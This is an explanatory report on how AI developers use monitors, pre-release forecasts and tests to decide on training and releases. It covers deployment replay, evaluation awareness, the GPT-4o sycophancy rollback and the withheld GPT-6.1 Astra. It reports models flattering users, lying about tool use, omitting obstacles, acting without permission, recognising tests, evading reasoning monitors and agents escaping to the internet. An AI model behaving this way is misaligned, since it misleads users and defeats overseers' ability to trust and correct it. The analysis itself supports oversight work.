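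Flags that are too unreliable to send to a person can still show a trend. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag a model as training proceeds, and uses the results when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. If false alarms stay at 20 per 10,000 episodes while total flags rise from 21 to 40, the number of episodes with misbehaviour has risen from about 1 to 20 per 10,000. Half of the 40 flags would still be false alarms. The comparison becomes unreliable if training also changes how the model writes acceptable text, because the false-alarm rate may then change too.

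Outside the company, customers handle most of the response themselves. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI uses an adapted version of the system for some external use of its most capable models, but doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the software supports it, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. A customer with no one on duty at night has the same problem as in the Friday example, and probably has less information about what the agent was meant to do.

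OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Repeated false alarms don't make software slower to respond, so the cost rule is a better guide for this action. If an unnecessary overnight pause wastes 5,000 dollars of computing and a break-in would cost a million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a break-in is above about 0.5%. The responder can investigate in the morning and restart the work if the alarm was false.

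## Forecasting how often a model will misbehave before it is released

The monitors described so far evaluate individual responses, tasks or sessions. Before releasing a model, a developer must estimate how often it will misbehave once millions of people use it. This warning is a forecast, such as 15 harmful responses per 100,000, and the developer can check it only after the release.

### What a clean test rules out

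Suppose a developer runs a new model on 300,000 prompts typical of real use and finds no failures. A test of $N$ prompts with no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about $3/N$, by the same calculation that set the minimum number of safe tasks for an alarm threshold. Here that limit is 1 in 100,000, so a service that writes 10 million responses a day could still produce 100 failures a day.

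| Highest failure rate still possible | Prompts needed, with no failures | Possible failures per 10 million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 1 |

Measuring a low failure rate takes even more data than ruling out a higher one. The relative error of a rate based on $k$ failures is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a developer who wants an error of 10% needs about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes about 10 million responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer responses. It finds which inputs tend to cause failures, tests those more often, and then corrects for the uneven selection. The method measured error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative error of about 1%. At the lower rate, plain sampling would need about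 100 million responses to match that precision.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Two prompts can both pass a test even if one gets a harmful response once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion. The first is more worrying, but a count of failures doesn't distinguish between them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by a team mostly at Anthropic, uses these differences in probability to forecast failures.

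The team uses "elicitation probability" to mean the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. This is the $r(x)$ that limits how well a probe can predict a response from the prompt alone. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst one should have an elicitation probability near $Q(100{,}000)$. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts can directly estimate $Q(100)$ and, roughly, $Q(1{,}000)$, but has to extrapolate to $Q(100{,}000)$.

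To do this, the team converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, whatever distribution they came from, under fairly general conditions. The team assumes one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution. High scores then become rarer along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

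$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

By definition, one prompt in $n$ exceeds the score $Q_\psi(n)$, so the left side equals $-\ln n$ there. Solving for the score and converting it back to a probability gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

The paper prints the first formula with a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from the line above it. The team estimates $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then enters the number of prompts expected after release.

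The formula implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts then multiplies $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ by two thirds, from 6 to 4. It should fall to about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would produce harmful output about 1.7% of the time, although a test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing.

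From these extrapolated values, the team also forecasts the share of prompts above a chosen danger level and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once. This chance grows with the number of prompts, so it can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. With a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

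### How far off the extrapolations were

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract information about each. The team fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When the team extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

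Across all settings, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Together, these figures imply that the remaining 28% of forecasts were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

These errors look worse than they are because most of the elicitation probabilities were tiny. To save computing, the team had measured only the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact, though a model could reveal that fact in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team instead sampled 100 or 500 responses per prompt and searched them for a keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, but these forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts. In cases where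 the worst prompt's elicitation probability passed 50% only after the evaluation, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time.

The method also worked for misaligned actions by the model itself. The team wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and asked the assistant multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist being shut down for an update. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in cases where no instructions used in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

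All these tests drew the evaluation prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they provide little evidence about attackers who change their approach when a model refuses. The extrapolation covered at most three orders of magnitude, but a large service might need six. Because the line is based on ten prompts, a different evaluation set can give a noticeably different forecast.

Small changes in wording add to that problem. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. One request about spreading xenophobia had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but a rewording raised the chance to 19%. An evaluation set with only the first wording would not have revealed the higher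 rate.

Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to measure elicitation probabilities without relying on a fixed sentence. They alter a model's activations to make it less safe, sample responses from this altered copy, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y_i \mid x)}\, \text{harm}(y_i)$$

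A judge model decides whether each response is harmful. If the altered copy of the model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could measure probabilities around 1 in 10,000 with 500 responses. Angell and colleagues then used extreme value theory to predict the highest probability of a harmful response among unseen prompts. The predictions were good, but the researchers had divided the rewordings at random, so almost every unseen prompt closely resembled one in the evaluation set.

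*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that searches for rare failures in steps. For example, it might find the worst 10% of prompts, generate variations that are at least as bad, and find the worst 10% of those. Three such steps reach failures that occur once in 1,000 prompts. RareTrap needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models write extremely long responses. However, its prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate failure rates in real use. To forecast those rates, a developer needs prompts that resemble what users will write.

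### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses conversations people had with its previous model to forecast how often a new one will misbehave. A program picks a random user message from a recent conversation and deletes everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next response. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades that response for 20 kinds of failure, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using a tool. The share of responses that fail is the forecast. After release, OpenAI grades the new model's real responses in the same way and compares their failure rate with the forecast.

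Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying details and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, so the forecasts cover only some of the ways people use the models.

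The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the usage data. The April forecasts were therefore a blind test, but anyone deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts.

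### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The published GPT-5.4 rates confirm it for that model. Six of the 20 categories show how much the quality varied, in failures per 100,000 responses:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast too low by a factor of |
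|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was for a sharp fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate tripled. Chance can't explain an error of this size, because a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain about 70 cases at the true rate and only three or four at the forecast rate.

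The simulation was better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had provoked failures in the past, was right in seven. Three of the existing test's six errors were ties on extremist content, because no model failed on any of those prompts. When Williams and colleagues included other kinds of failure, such as lying about tools, the simulation's accuracy on large changes was 84%. For the 14 smaller changes in disallowed content, the simulation was right eight times and the existing test nine times, so neither did much better than guessing.

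A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories. Williams and colleagues had planned to compare the methods by a score that measures how improbable the real counts were under each forecast, and on that score the simulation did no better on average across the categories (p = 0.66). They point out that it did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least 1.5, but this comparison favours the simulation because the assumption of no change is wrong in every category selected this way. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change that much.

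The simulation's advantage over estimates from the existing test is also uncertain. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the competing estimates after seeing the results, so they no longer treat this as confirming their hypothesis. With the March forecasts, the p-value had been 0.13.

To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removes any difference between old and new users. Most of the largest errors remained, so they must have come from differences between the simulation and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference in the software that generates the responses. It has since fixed this, but would need a later release to confirm that the large errors are gone.

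### Comparing a forecast with a release limit

Suppose a developer will release a model only if a certain failure occurs at most 20 times per 100,000 responses, and the forecast is 15. If the forecast could be too low by the typical factor of 1.5, the true rate could be 22.5, so the forecast doesn't clear the limit. In general, the developer needs

$$\text{forecast} \times \text{error factor} \le \text{limit}$$

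With an error factor of 1.5, the highest acceptable forecast is 13.3. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly tenfold, and a tenfold error would lower the highest acceptable forecast to 2.

The median error is 1.5, so about half of all errors are larger. For GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 forecasts were off by more than 1.5, and all nine were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

The GPT-5.4 data also show what a larger safety margin costs. Imagine that the limit of 20 applied to every category. Ten categories turned out to be below it in real use and ten above it. Treating a forecast that fails to clear the limit as an alarm gives the following errors:

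| Error factor | Highest forecast that clears the limit | False alarms, of 10 acceptable categories | Missed, of 10 unacceptable categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no margin) | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 13.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

The tenfold margin would hold back nearly every acceptable category and still let calculator hacking through. It also makes sample size a problem, because a forecast of 2 per 100,000 from 200,000 replays is based on only four failures. With so few, the true rate in the simulation could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 5 per 100,000 through chance alone.

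A more efficient precaution may be to use the forecast or the previous model's rate, whichever is higher. For GPT-5.4, this would have reduced the worst underestimate from a factor of 21 to a factor of 3.5, and the number of forecasts that were too low by more than a factor of 1.5 from nine to five. This rule comes from looking at the results of one release, so it needs testing on others. It would also hide real improvements, such as the fall in help with violent wrongdoing.

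### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A forecast can also be wrong because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem called evaluation awareness. Replayed conversations should make tests harder to recognise, since real people wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation looked like a test. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour. Third, they searched that reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model's work would be overseen or scored.

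| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% |

The model recognised tests of ability, such as standard programming problems, just as easily as tests for scheming. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

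The results for replay are encouraging, but they come from the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations containing its own earlier responses. In an actual forecast, those responses come from an older model, and a new model might notice the difference. The two measures based on written reasoning also miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

Evaluation awareness can make a forecast too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In one later OpenAI study, models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The experiments suggested that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is about. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them even though its rates were wrong. A developer therefore can't correct a forecast for evaluation awareness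 by simply raising the predicted rate of misbehavior.

### New uses, long tasks and failures the grader misses

Old conversations show how people used the old model. If a new model can manage a company's accounts, people will ask it to, and a replay of old conversations will contain few such requests. Even without a new model, use changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more within the lifetime of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which would reduce the effect of gradual changes but wouldn't account for a new kind of use.

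Each replay also covers only one response, so it can't fully capture a failure that develops over several exchanges as the user reacts to what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but ChatGPT conversations may be a poor guide to agents that work for hours.

An agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. An unreleased model can't safely repeat them on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' replies. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to GPT-5.4 as a coding agent and replayed them with GPT-5.5. Then they showed a model one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated run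 only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to online services raised this to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

One model couldn't distinguish the runs, but a stronger model might. In a later account, written after GPT-6.2, OpenAI concedes that inconsistencies in simulated tool replies can reveal the test, and that models are getting better at noticing them. Replay therefore shares this weakness with handwritten tests, so the company has to keep checking its forecasts against real use.

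Comparing a forecast with the rate measured after release doesn't reveal failures the grader misses both times. Suppose the true rate is 40 per 100,000 and the grader recognises half of the failures, both in the pre-release replay and in real use. The forecast and the later measurement would both be 20 per 100,000, so the forecast would look accurate despite being half the true rate. Graders that rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception would also become less reliable if models learned to hide their intentions.

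A grader also has to be told what to look for, so OpenAI uses an automated audit to search the replayed responses for new kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues report that this audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model was released. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Finding one fairly common failure in hindsight is weak evidence that the audit would find others.

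OpenAI says that the experiments could not be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain no failure 37% of the time. For the rarest and most serious failures, the later account proposes using auditing agents to search for situations that provoke them. One such search found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. This method can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen.

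### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Regulators and independent researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often 64% of the time.

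In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study with five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. To be that confident that a model meets a limit of 20 failures per 100,000, an outside evaluator would need a forecast below 2 per 100,000, or at most one failure in 100,000 replays. A warning would be easier to justify, since a forecast of 300 per 100,000, divided by 11, would still mean a rate of at least 27, which is above the limit.

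The forecasts were worst for agent-related failures, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, where errors were about 37 times as large as for other failures. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and about two thirds of the sample contained no more than two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for one category, concealed uncertainty.

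Public conversations allow outsiders to compare models from different companies on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as invented facts, so the agreement may be weak evidence about rare and serious ones. They also acknowledge that the judge might be biased towards OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking.

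Outsiders still depend on developers to learn how large the errors are. Sheahan and Carroll could calculate the factor of 11 only because they had OpenAI's private data, and the factor may differ for another company's models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may represent OpenAI's users better than other companies' users. If other developers published the same comparison for their own models, an outside evaluator would know how much margin to add to each forecast.

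## How warnings have entered release decisions

A forecast or test result prevents harm only if someone is willing to hold a model back because of it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, despite doubts from some of its own testers, and withdrew the update within days. In September 2026, the company shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in internal tests.

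### The update that flattered users

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That can be dangerous when people ask a chatbot for advice about their health or relationships.

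OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals rate the model's responses. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

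Before the release, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
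| Sycophancy test | – | None in the release process |

Staff at the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that work had become a test that a new model had to pass. The testers' instructions didn't mention sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

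The user trial was a poor substitute for the missing test. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. A short trial also favours flattery, which may please users at first but harm them over months. In its first, briefer account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback.

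OpenAI relied on the measured results over the testers' impressions and began the release on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the model's flattery clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The testers' doubts were the only early warning, because the signals on Sunday detected the problem after the update had already reached ChatGPT's users.

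### What a tester's objection is worth

A tester who says that a model feels off doesn't produce a score, but a developer can still treat an objection as an alarm with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of updates are bad, and that testers object to 60% of bad updates and 15% of good ones. Then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.03}{0.1725} \approx 17\%$$

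If releasing a bad update is nine times as harmful as delaying a good one, the rule from the first section puts the threshold at 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The release should therefore wait, even though there is an 83% chance that nothing is wrong with it. This holds as long as testers object to fewer than about 28% of good updates. Above that rate, their objections alone would not justify a delay.

Good trial results can outweigh an objection only if bad updates tend to do worse in trials. If users like 90% of good updates, and testers and users make unrelated mistakes, users would have to like at most 47% of bad updates for a good result to bring the probability of a bad update back below 10%. That may be realistic for updates that make the model slow or forgetful. But if users liked 95% of updates that make the model flatter them, a good result would slightly raise the probability of a bad update,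 from 17% to 18%.

A developer could hardly measure these rates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, if 5% of updates were bad, OpenAI would see one bad update every four years on average. Estimating how often testers object to bad updates would take decades, and the testers and the models would have changed long before then.

Instead of withholding the update, OpenAI could have spent a few days writing a test for whatever was bothering the testers. If that short delay is a tenth as harmful as a long one, and the test reliably finds the fault, the threshold falls to about 1%. That is below the 5% base rate, so the test would be worth running on every update, even when no one objects.

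OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its release process after the episode. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and it promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its most demanding promise was to block launches because of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. In the post, OpenAI doesn't specify how many testers have to object or how strongly.

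### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI confirmed the later decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra come from an interview that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal in September, which other outlets then reported. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. A longer extract appears in thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on both counts. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken,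 and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

One of the model's improvements may be connected to its faults. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. An agent that keeps working past obstacles will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are deliberate restrictions. Jain said that the right balance was hard to find. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and reuse the base model for later versions.

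Jain's on-the-record statement as a named executive is good evidence of why OpenAI acted, but weaker evidence of how bad the model was. Jain described the results without giving the failure rates or the limit that OpenAI applied, so an outsider can't tell whether the model missed that limit narrowly or by a wide margin.

The decision was also separate from OpenAI's pause in training that month, which came after a model had reached the internet. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on television that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

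In 2025 some people were uneasy despite good test results, whereas in 2026 the test results were bad. The 2026 results concerned deception, which OpenAI had not usually treated as a reason to block a launch before the GPT-4o episode, so the company appears to have kept its promise to let such tests stop a release. The 2026 decision did not test OpenAI's harder promise, to stop a release on testers' impressions when the results look good.

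The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out whether the alarm about it was false. Users complain about a bad release within days, as they did with GPT-4o, but they can't show that a model they never used was good and withheld by mistake. A developer that learns only from the errors it can see will therefore learn much more about missed detections than about false alarms. Data from staff who used the withheld model could partly fill this gap.

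### What the next model's tests add

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, discusses extracts from the card that compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra model. The new models performed about as well on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak at first, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still investigating why the models omit obstacles.

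Within two months, OpenAI withheld one model partly for misreporting its work, and released another that was worse than its predecessor at a related form of honesty. The decisions may be consistent, since failing to mention an obstacle can be less serious than lying about an action, and the released model may have declined less. But they suggest that a decline from the previous model doesn't automatically block a release.

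If a developer judges each model only against the one before it, small declines can add up. Suppose that each new model misreports its work 10% more often than the last, and that the developer considers each increase acceptable. After seven releases, the rate will have almost doubled. A fixed limit on the rate would prevent this.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that evaluations will become more misleading over time, so similar scores may hide a decline. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate is 1.6%. If a later model recognises 60%, the measured rate falls to 0.8% even if the model behaves no better outside tests.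 Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since OpenAI has found models that respected warnings more often in real use than in tests.

### When warnings stop training

A developer can act on a warning long before release. OpenAI now divides a model's development into research, internal use and external release, and a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company assumes it can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely.

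When monitors flag more misbehaviour during training, OpenAI can continue, modify or pause the run, and the cost rule extends to these three options. Suppose that a rise in flags may mean that the model is learning to misbehave, and let $p$ be the probability that it does. Continuing the run would then do 10 million dollars of damage if the problem is real. Modifying it, for example by removing a faulty set of training tasks, costs 200,000 dollars and prevents 60% of the damage. Pausing costs a million dollars and prevents all of it. In millions of dollars, the expected costs are

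$$\text{continue} = 10p, \qquad \text{modify} = 0.2 + 4p, \qquad \text{pause} = 1$$

Continuing has the lowest expected loss if $p$ is below about 3%, modifying the run has the lowest between 3% and 20%, and pausing has the lowest above 20%. A moderately reliable signal can therefore be enough to justify modifying a run but not pausing it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. Teams that receive such an alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Without this rule, an agent might continue a real violation while people argue about an unclear alert, but the rule can also cause unnecessary pauses. Suppose that 10 of 100 critical alerts are real and that responders dismiss 60 of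 the 90 false ones in time. They would then pause work 40 times, and 30 of those pauses would be unnecessary. In August 2026 the rule applied to all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and to any use of Astra with tools. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

Other pauses have followed incidents instead of single alerts. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI says it restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Many of those requirements concerned the training environment, such as isolating it from the internet. This focus makes sense after an escape, because a model that can't get out does less damage, even if it is flagged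 as often as before.

OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and its researchers turned the failures they had observed into new evaluations. Models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. This is some evidence that tests built from real failures can predict later behaviour, at least for failures of the same kind. Such tests wouldn't have helped with sycophancy in April 2025 unless OpenAI had already recognised an earlier case.

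### Arguing that a risk is acceptable

Most warnings described so far give a developer a reason to stop, but companies in other industries must justify going ahead, which they do in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of advanced AI and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Researchers at Anthropic would ideally like a safety case to establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. They doubt that anyone can guarantee safety mathematically, and they expect a full case to run to hundreds of pages.

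A simplified example shows how a warning would enter the argument. Suppose a developer claims that its agents will break out of their isolated environment at most once in a million tasks. The argument might multiply three rates. Agents try to break out in 1 task in 10,000, the monitors miss 10% of attempts, and the isolation fails to stop 5% of the attempts that the monitors miss. The expected number of escapes is

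$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

which supports the claim. Now suppose that the monitors' flags rise during training, and an investigation finds that attempts have become three times as common. The expected number rises to 1.5, so the claim fails and the developer has to strengthen a safeguard or stop. The multiplication also makes a doubtful assumption visible. An agent clever enough to evade the monitors may also be better at defeating the isolation. If half of the missed attempts succeeded, the original estimate would be 5 escapes instead of 0.5.

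On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend reviewing training tasks by hand, storing agents' records where nobody can alter them, and setting limits on how often a model may recognise tests before the developer must stop. They also call for live monitoring with a high detection rate and alerts that can pause a run automatically. thezvi lists further elements, including written dissents, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

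OpenAI presented full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" rather than an immediate requirement. It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee. By November it said it had introduced processes such as safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

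thezvi welcomed the guidelines but objected that a long list of precautions may not amount to a sound argument for a sufficiently intelligent system. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. This would matter in the example above, where the developer needs the number of attempts to calculate the number of escapes. If it recorded only successful escapes, it would have almost no data until the argument had already failed.

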